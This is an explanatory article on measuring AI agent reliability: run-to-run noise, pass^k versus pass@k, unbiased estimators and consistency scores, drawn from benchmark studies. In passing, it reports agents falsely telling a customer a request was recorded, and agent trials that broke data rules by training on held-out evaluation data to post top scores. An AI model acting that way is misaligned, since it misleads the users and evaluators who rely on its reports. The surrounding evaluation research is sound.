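# Repeated trials and run-to-run variance in judging AI agent reliability

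## Why does the same agent pass a task once and fail it the next time?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to carry out a task. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that each have a fixed starting state and an automatic check of success. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it passes, usually from one attempt at each. But an agent that passes a task today can fail it tomorrow with the same model, instructions and starting files. A single score is therefore a noisy measure of reliability, and a rise of two or three points from one version to the next may be a real improvement or may be luck. Telling the two apart requires repeated attempts at the same tasks and statistical analysis of the results.

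SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and a user asked for a way to loop over a Paginator directly, page by page. The agent is given the request and the Django source code from that time, and has to edit the code. Unit tests then check whether the edit works.

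A trial is one attempt by an agent at this task. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one trial for each of the 500 tasks. The scaffold is the software between the model and the source code that gives the model its tools and feeds their results back to it. "Agent" here always means a model and a scaffold together. The trajectory is the full record of what the model wrote and what the environment returned during a trial. The success probability p is the chance that a given agent passes a given task on one trial. Nobody can observe p directly, but the score of a single run is an estimate of its average over all tasks, which is called pass@1.

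*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two trials of a Django task by the same agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The first 93 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) were identical. At token 94, the agent's reasoning turned to searching for the Paginator class in the first trial and to checking the Django source code in the second. It then searched a single file in the first trial and a whole directory in the second. In the first trial, the agent found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed the task. In the second, it read more of the surrounding code and passed. These two trials are not enough to prove that the different wording at token 94 caused the failure, because every later token could also vary. Testing that would take many restarts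 from token 94 with each wording.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar cause is deliberate random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At 1 they stay unchanged, lower values shift weight towards the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw changes all the probabilities after it. A different draw can also lead an agent to run a different command, which returns different output, and soon the two trajectories contain different information about the problem.

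The two Django trials above differed even though both ran at temperature 0, which ought to eliminate this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is, which is effectively random to the user. The code splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the order of additions affects the result because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processor cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the essay notes that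 the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same graphics processor, gives exactly the same bits every time.

Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the sums so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly: a separate test load took 42 seconds, compared with 26 on the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports much the same for SGLang, another program for serving models. Over 50 repetitions, the normal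 mode produced up to 18 different outputs on one test, while the deterministic mode produced only one on every test.

Developers who control the server and accept the slowdown can solve the serving problem, but this does not make an agent repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, combined temperature 0 with this kind of serving, and their agents still passed some tasks on one trial and failed them on another, so some of the variation must come from outside the model.

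The web is a likely cause, because search results change and pages disappear. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-search questions with no fixed set of pages, so scores depend partly on the search service and the state of the web at the time. A successor, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents. Even then, a tool can respond more slowly on one trial than on another and cause a command to exceed its time limit.

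The tests that grade an agent's work can also give different verdicts from run to run, though on SWE-bench Verified they rarely do. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 finished code edits from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. They graded each edit three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two edits, both for the same task, got verdicts that varied across the six repetitions. Another 23 got a verdict that differed from the archived one all six times, some because the list of required tests had changed since, others because the tests needed a web address that the new set-up blocked. Such differences affect comparisons between new and old scores, but they are not run-to-run variance. Since the verdict hardly changes when the edit is held fixed,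 nearly all the variation between runs must arise while the agent is working. The edits came from only three software projects, however, and graders elsewhere may be less consistent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the same researchers found accepted solutions that crashed intermittently on 2 of 59 tasks, and on one of these the reference solution crashed as well.

In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer. Its replies are also sampled randomly, so the agent faces a somewhat different conversation on each trial. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, across 375 tasks from the τ-bench family of benchmarks. Over seven simulated customers, the average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and the score on retail tasks from 58.8% to 88.6%. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark where agents may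 ask the user for help, shows a smaller effect, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two completion scores, which its developers describe as minimal. Even so, the same agent scored 39.2 on the first of them with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. Swapping the user model changes the test conditions, so these gaps are not themselves run-to-run noise, but they do make two scores hardly comparable unless the same model played the user in both.

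A trial can fail because of the hardware it runs on. Coding agents usually work inside a container, a sealed-off part of a machine with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports on the company's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, on its own cluster. As many as 6% of tasks failed through container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster treated each task's recommended memory as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so a brief spike could kill the container. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from this strict enforcement to no limit. Container errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 points in total.

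Up to three times the allowance, the score changed only within the noise, because most of the killed trials would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. With more memory, agents could complete approaches that tight limits rule out, such as installing a large set of statistical packages before writing any code. Generous hardware therefore makes some tasks easier as well as making the measurement steadier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten trials each. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method and gives every task the same eight-hour limit. Its maintainers report fewer time-outs and errors than in version 3.0. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model servers, but did not measure the effect.

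### How far apart identical runs land

Bjarnason and colleagues made the fullest measurement of all this together. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding), and Devstral-2 (a larger coding model from the French company Mistral). Each model worked in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal, so that none of the models could have been trained with it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features and is the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it. Each of these six agents ran at a recommended temperature (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview, 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at temperature 0. Each of the resulting twelve configurations ran ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories and 25.58 billion tokens.

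The table gives the mean score of the ten runs in percent, with the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
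| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The standard deviations run from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 in the least steady. Those gaps are about as large as the standard deviations imply, since the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are typically some three standard deviations apart. At a standard deviation of 1.5, a leaderboard reader can expect two runs of the same unchanged agent to differ by 2 points or more about one time in three, and by 3 points or more about one time in six.

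Temperature 0 did not reduce the noise in any of the six agents, and the standard deviation rose in four of them. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these results don't establish that temperature 0 adds noise. The 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1.3 for the lowest value, 0.7, and about 1.2 to 3.3 for the highest, 1.8. The drop in performance is much clearer for DeepSWE-preview, which lost 11 points at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Devstral-2 scored about the same either way. Setting the temperature to 0 to get a repeatable score may therefore lower an agent's performance without making its score more repeatable.

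Pairs of trajectories diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 and 32. In every case, the split came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Greedy decoding delays the split, but a delay of fifty tokens hardly matters in a trajectory of many thousands.

The amount of noise depends on how many tasks have a success probability well between 0 and 1. A task that an agent always fails adds none, however long it is. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the noise, and they may be right, but this does not follow from early divergence alone. Nearly all pairs of trajectories already diverge, yet most tasks get the same verdict in every run because different routes often lead to the same result.

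### The size of run noise

That last point has an exact form. Take a fixed set of N tasks and an agent with success probability p on one of them. Record a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average result on the task is p. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p; a fail lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

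p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is 0.09 at p = 0.9, and it vanishes when the agent always passes or always fails. The score of a run is the sum of N such results divided by N. If the trials are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². One factor of N turns the total into an average, the other remains, and the square root gives the standard deviation:

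run noise = √( mean of p(1 − p) over the tasks / N ).

Dividing a mean p(1 − p) of 0.11 by N = 500 gives 0.00022, whose square root is 0.0148, or about 1.5 percentage points. This matches the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed because the 0.11 was calculated from that median, so a separate set of repeated runs is a better check. Two trials of one task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), since the pass can come first or second. The share of tasks whose verdict changes between two runs, known as churn, is therefore on average twice the mean of p(1 − p). *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that two identical runs on SWE-bench Pro agreed on 84%, 80% and 88% of tasks for three different models. Halving the disagreement gives estimates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06 for the mean of p(1 − p). On a benchmark of 500 tasks, these would mean run noise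 of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.1 points, about the same size as the 1.5 points above despite the different benchmark and models.

The formula also shows that agents with the same pass@1 can have different amounts of run-to-run noise, and one run of each isn't enough to tell them apart. One agent might always pass 65 of 500 tasks, always fail 215, and have an even chance on the other 220. Its pass@1 is 35%, its mean p(1 − p) is 0.11, and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. A second agent that passes the same 175 tasks every time and fails the rest also has a pass@1 of 35%, but its score never changes. A third agent, with p = 0.35 on every task, has the same pass@1 and a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

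The formula's weak assumption is that tasks succeed or fail independently. If a slow afternoon on the model server hurts many tasks in the same run, their results rise and fall together, and the formula underestimates the noise. An average covariance of just 0.0001 between pairs of tasks, too small to notice on any one pair, would raise the noise in the example from 1.5 to 1.8 points. That sensitivity is a good reason to take Anthropic's remark about the time of day seriously and to spread repeated runs over several days.

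The same arithmetic applies to Jain and Sandhu's comparison of simulated customers, which ran only one trial per task with each customer. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing every task, the noisiest possible case, each customer's average over the four groups of tasks would have run noise of about 2.7 points. The highest and lowest of seven equivalent customers would then typically be about 7 points apart. The observed gap was 15.2 points, so luck can't plausibly explain all of it.

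### What pass or fail hides

A pass/fail verdict is a coarse summary of what an agent delivered. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) scores repeated attempts at one task on a continuous scale. The agent has to improve a working program that trains a statistical model to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the finished model's AUC on a million flights that no agent saw. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, where 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting program scores 0.7148. The study paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, and each of the six pairings attempted the task 52 times with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine.

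Scores varied more between trials of the same pairing than between pairings. Excluding ten trials that broke the task's data rules, the median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its own trials, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095 from lowest to highest. When two pairings on the same model were compared by their averages over three trials each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Most of the variation between trials arose because the agents wrote better programs in some trials than in others, and scoring added little to it. The test flights contribute an error of about 0.0005, and scores moved by about 0.0002 when the researchers retrained some of the delivered programs from scratch.

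Some differences between models were real despite the noise. Over a further 156 trials, a larger model from one of the two families averaged 0.0091 higher than the smaller one, a difference of more than seven standard errors. With only one trial of each, though, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time. Three trials were too few to rank the agents but enough to get a better program, since keeping the best rule-abiding one of three raised the median score by 0.0081.

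Suppose a benchmark scored this task as pass or fail. If the bar is to beat the starting program, every rule-abiding trial passes, the weakest by 0.0007 and the best by 0.0547, so the success probability appears to be 1 and the run noise zero. If the bar is 0.74, OpenCode with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, whose trials average 0.7403, passes roughly half the time, which is as noisy as a pass-or-fail task can be. If the bar is 0.76, it never passes, because its best result in 52 trials was 0.7578. The programs are the same in all three cases. The success probability depends on the bar as well as the agent, and an agent that passes every time can still produce work that varies a good deal.

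A minimum score alone would also have accepted nine of the ten trials that broke the rules. Five of the ten had trained on labelled data set aside for evaluation, and five had computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These ten trials included the seven highest scores of the 312. Some of the hidden variation appeared later, when the researchers retrained the delivered programs, including those from the larger model, and applied them to flights from the following year. About two thirds of the average gain disappeared, and 33 of 446 rule-abiding programs scored below the starting program, though none had done so on the original test.

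## What does pass^k measure, and how is it estimated?

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and an agent with a six-in-ten chance on each task both have a pass@1 of 60%. The metric pass^k (read "pass hat k") separates them. It is the chance that an agent passes a task on all of k independent trials, averaged over the tasks of a benchmark. On one task with success probability p, that chance is p multiplied by itself k times, so

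pass^k = mean of p^k over the tasks.

An older metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k trials passes. All k trials fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success probability.

### From writing code to serving customers

The older metric, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and found at least one correct program for 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each. One success is enough because a developer can run unit tests on all 100 programs, keep one that passes and delete the rest, losing only computing time.

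Customer service doesn't work that way, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for it. The benchmark, built at the customer-service company Sierra, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to return the bottle and tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

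The conversation can take any course. When it ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. This check is strict about results but misses some policy violations. For example, an agent still passes if it processes the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm, which the policy requires.

pass^k is the chance that an agent handles the same request correctly in all k trials. The trials stand for k customers who bring that request to, say, an online shop. The shop can't handle one customer's request eight times and keep the best result, because a single wrong refund changes her order, and she has no unit tests to tell her that it was wrong. In τ-bench, the database and the customer's instruction stay fixed between trials. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so pass^k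 also measures how well the agent copes with different wordings of the same request.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, passed 61.2% of trials on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%.

### Estimating pass^k from repeated trials

Testers run each task n times and count the passes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k on that task as

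C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible sets of k trials in which every trial passed.

If an agent passed a task in 6 of 8 trials, pass^4 is estimated from the C(8, 4) = 70 different sets of four trials. Of these sets, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only passes, so the estimate is 15/70 = 0.214. Drawing four trials one after another without replacement gives the same result: 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.214.

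Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴ = 0.316, which is almost 50% higher than the estimate from drawing trials without replacement. This method effectively puts each trial back before drawing the next, so one pass can count up to four times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that reusing an old trial is not a substitute for running a new one.

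The formula with C(c, k) is unbiased, which means that it gives the right answer on average over many repeats of the whole experiment. The eight trials are independent, so any four chosen before the run all pass with probability p⁴. If each of the 70 possible sets of four scores 1 when all its trials pass and 0 otherwise, its expected score is p⁴, and so is the expected average over all 70 sets. The overlap between sets doesn't change this, because expected values add up even when the quantities depend on each other.

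The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, even in the smallest case. If p = 0.5, the true value of pass^2 is 0.25. In two trials, the agent passes neither a quarter of the time, one half the time and both a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.25. The shortcut's average is too high because overestimating p raises p^k by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. With eight trials of a task whose true p is 0.75, the shortcut would average 0.393 for pass^4, when the true value is 0.316.

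The formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-trial sets that contain at least one pass. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 against the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which underestimates pass@k. Using the observed pass rate c/n in this way makes an agent look less capable on pass@k and more consistent on pass^k.

Both formulas need at least k trials per task and assume that the trials are independent and have the same success probability p. Eight trials run in one afternoon may pass or fail together more often than eight trials spread over a month, and the estimate of pass^8 would then be too high for an agent that has to work every day.

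### Why a benchmark average cannot be raised to the power k

GPT-4o's average success rate on the shop tasks was 61.2%, which raised to the eighth power is about 2%. The measured pass^8 was about twelve times that. The two would match only if GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every task. Its chances differed considerably between tasks, and on those it almost never failed, its chance of passing all eight trials was nearly as high as its chance of passing one. Each task's chance of success therefore has to be raised to the eighth power before averaging across tasks.

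The two agents at 60% are the extremes. The one that always solves the same tasks has a pass^8 and a pass@8 of 60%, because retrying never changes its results. The one with p = 0.6 on every task has a pass^8 of 1.7% and a pass@8 of 99.9%. GPT-4o fell in between. An agent that always solves 24% of the tasks and has a 49% chance on each of the others would fit its results, but so would many others, because two numbers can't determine the whole distribution of success rates across tasks.

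As k grows, p^k shrinks towards zero for every p below 1 and stays at 1 when p is 1. pass^k therefore falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can solve at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass^k as approaching 0% and pass@k as approaching 100% by k = 10. That is roughly right for the agent in its example, which has a 75% chance of success per trial, but not for a benchmark where the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others.

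A real agent may have no task that it is certain to pass (p = 1). At p = 0.999, it passes twenty trials in a row 98% of the time, but a thousand in a row only 37% of the time. Broadly, a task counts almost fully toward pass^k when its chance of failure is far below 1/k, and hardly at all when that chance is far above 1/k. A pass^8 of 95% would therefore give little assurance to a shop that gets the same request a thousand times a day.

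### The link to run noise

Subtracting pass^2 from pass^1 gives

pass^1 − pass^2 = mean of p − mean of p² = mean of p(1 − p),

which is the quantity that determines run noise. On a benchmark of N tasks, run noise is therefore √((pass^1 − pass^2) / N), and churn is on average twice the difference. Anyone who publishes both numbers and the count of tasks has in effect published the run noise, provided that tasks pass and fail independently of each other.

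The difference between pass@1 and pass^2 is the chance that an agent passes one trial of a task and fails the next. A fail followed by a pass is equally likely, so pass@2 exceeds pass@1 by the same amount. For a task with c passes in n trials, the unbiased estimate of this difference is c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)). With 6 passes in 8 trials, this is 12/56 = 0.214, which equals the earlier estimate of pass^4 only by coincidence.

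On τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, run noise would be 4.6 points for an agent with p = 0.6 on every task, and 4.1 points for the mixture suggested above for GPT-4o. When Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o trial of each shop task to study failures, 75 of the 115 had passed. That is 65.2%, or 4 points above the model's average, which is an unremarkable gap given this much noise.

pass^2 also shows how much the success probabilities differ between tasks, since pass^2 − (pass^1)² is the variance of p across the benchmark. The two differences always add up to pass^1 × (1 − pass^1), which is 0.24 for any agent at 60%. For the agent that always solves the same tasks, all of it is variation between tasks. For the agent with p = 0.6 everywhere, all of it is variation between trials of the same task. Milletarì and Kundu build their analysis on this split because more trials per task reduce only the second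 kind of error.

### Results in 2026

The metric is now used beyond its first benchmark. Sierra reports that Anthropic discusses it in the documents that accompany new Claude models. Sierra also released a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, in June 2025, in which the simulated customer can act on the shared environment too. τ³-bench followed in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, this version adds voice calls and a banking setting, and corrects wrong or ambiguous answers in the older tasks, many of them found by an Amazon audit. Such errors distort reliability figures because even a perfect agent always fails when the expected answer is wrong, and may fail occasionally when the instruction is ambiguous. In the GPT-4o failure study, 4 of the 40 failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

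Leading models now often pass more than 80% of trials in the older domains. The banking domain is harder because its rules are scattered over 698 documents and an average task draws on 18.6 of them. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3% for GPT-5.2, the best model at the March release. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that a success is followed by three more on the same task, which rose from 36% to 55%. The later model was more capable and more consistent, although part of the change may come from the test, because Sierra standardised the search tools and raised the reasoning effort to the maximum between the two results.

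Thinkingbox, from researchers at Microsoft and three universities, uses more trials per task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of its 507 business tasks 20 times per model. In one task, described in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent has to obtain the booking reference, record the request, close the support ticket correctly and mention that the hotel can't guarantee the room. An agent may well tell the guest that it has added the request when the booking is unchanged. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed trials by twelve models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation cleanly, so a customer would often have had no reason to try again.

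The early headline result was that GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 65% and a pass^20 of 25%. The current version of the benchmark paper covers 18 models, and the table shows results on the 507 tasks for the six with the highest pass@1. The last column is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, which with 20 trials is the share of tasks that the model passed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 trials | Passed some | Passed none | pass^20 |
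|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to the two imaginary agents at 60%. Their pass@1 scores differ by less than one point, but the number of tasks Astra passed on every trial was more than three times Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. Only 129 tasks had a mix of passes and failures for Astra, so its run noise can't be much above 1.1 points. Kimi-K3 had 408 such tasks, so its run noise could be as high as 2 points. A business that only gives its agent the kinds of request it handles reliably would prefer Astra. One that can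 check each result and try again would prefer Kimi-K3.

Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 than the table above for most models because they use the shortcut. They argue that the unbiased estimate hardly distinguishes between weak models, since it is zero for every task with fewer than k passes. But the shortcut favours inconsistent agents. It gives a task with 19 passes in 20 a score of 0.36 instead of zero, which raises GPT-5.4 from 25.2% to 30.6% but Astra only from 45.6% to 46.9%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 16. The 47.53% reported for Claude Opus 5 matches 241/507, so it appears to come from the unbiased formula and isn't comparable with the rest. Using the unbiased estimate with a smaller k would have distinguished between weak models without adding bias, since every task with at least five passes contributes to pass^5.

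A high k also magnifies the effect of small faults that have nothing to do with the model. Thinkingbox counts system errors, such as a failed connection to the model server, as failed trials. If these errors affected 1% of trials at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% and a pass^20 of 82%. The simulated customer may also cause failures, and one misleading customer in twenty conversations can be enough to make an agent fail a task under pass^20. Two language models checked 19,390 of the customer's messages and flagged 6.3% for inventing facts, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined.

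### When one success is enough

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that developers should rarely use pass@k for agents. Brooker compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that passes when it shows a 20. The die succeeds 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows, so a fairly small k can make almost anything look good. People who get one success in ten attempts think the agent is junk. Their work also tends to consist of several steps that must all succeed, so the chance of completing it falls with every step. Brooker considers pass^k a much better metric for such work.

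A large enough k can make almost any agent look good on pass@k or bad on pass^k. For example, an agent that passes 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of 37%. Either metric needs a k that matches the intended use, with pass@1 reported beside it.

A stronger reason for caution is that pass@k assumes someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Codex that solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick a program, but only 44.5% when they picked the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. The gain over a single attempt therefore fell from about 40 percentage points to about 7 without the tests.

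When a dependable check exists, pass@k describes what a user gets. Brooker accepts it for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person waiting on each attempt. Five attempts at a task with p = 0.5 cost five times as much as one, but all five fail only 3% of the time. One success is also enough when searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, or when attacking an agent. Someone who can try a hundred times to extract a password needs to succeed only once, so a security tester should count the attack as successful if any attempt works.

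pass@k is useful during development too. Anthropic notes that when a leading model fails all of a hundred trials, the usual cause is a broken task. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how many tasks an agent can solve but doesn't solve consistently, and further training may make those successes more frequent. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after such training on Thinkingbox, pass@1 and the estimates of pass^k had risen, while pass@20 had hardly moved. They caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve.

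Tuning an agent for pass@k can also make it less consistent. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

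## What does pass^k leave out, and what do other consistency measures add?

An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task has a pass^5 of 17%. If that chance rises to 80% on every task, pass^5 rises to 33%. But pass^5 would also rise to 33% if the agent always passed 28% of the tasks and had a 58% chance of passing each of the others. Its average success rate would still be 70%, so it would fail as often as before, but on fewer tasks.

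pass^k therefore mixes ability with consistency. It rises when the agent succeeds more often, and also when its successes bunch together on the same tasks. A fully deterministic agent, such as a program that replays one recorded trial of each task, has a pass^20 equal to its pass^1 without solving anything new. Several researchers have proposed measures of consistency that are meant to leave ability out.

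### Reliability scores for 15 models

The broadest attempt is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton team (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team borrowed four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency under the same conditions, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety when the agent fails. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers that take web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning to find. From τ-bench, the team used 26 airline tasks after dropping 24 defective ones. The protocol called for five trials of every task, at temperature 0 where the provider lets users set it.

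Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't automatically bring reliability. They used only one scaffold per benchmark. They also warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings, though temperature 0 gave no such reliability benefit on SWE-bench Verified.

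How much the flat curve means depends on what goes into the score. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the project's dashboard, gives component scores that fit an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately. Whether repeated trials get the same verdict, the property pass^k depends on, makes up a third of the consistency score and so only a ninth of the total.

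### Outcome consistency

The measure behind that ninth is called outcome consistency. Dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives, for one task,

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²,

and outcome consistency is the mean of this over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, 0.64 if p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 if p is one half. Since the mean of p(1 − p) is pass^1 − pass^2,

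outcome consistency = 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2).

It also equals 1 minus twice the expected churn.

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. That is harmless if readers also look at accuracy, but it can make trends misleading. Suppose that successive models raise the success rate p from 0.2 to 0.8 on every task. Outcome consistency falls from 0.36 to 0 and then returns to 0.36, while pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. Models that have begun to solve hard tasks half the time will look less consistent than models that never solve them. So if outcome consistency looks flat while accuracy rises, users who need five successes in a row may still have gained a lot. Rabanser and colleagues notice this effect on GAIA, where some models are more consistent on harder questions, probably because they fail them every time.

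The measure also depends on accuracy. It cannot be lower than (2 × pass^1 − 1)², so an agent with either 95% or 5% accuracy scores at least 0.81. It can take any value from 0 to 1 only for agents with accuracy near 50%.

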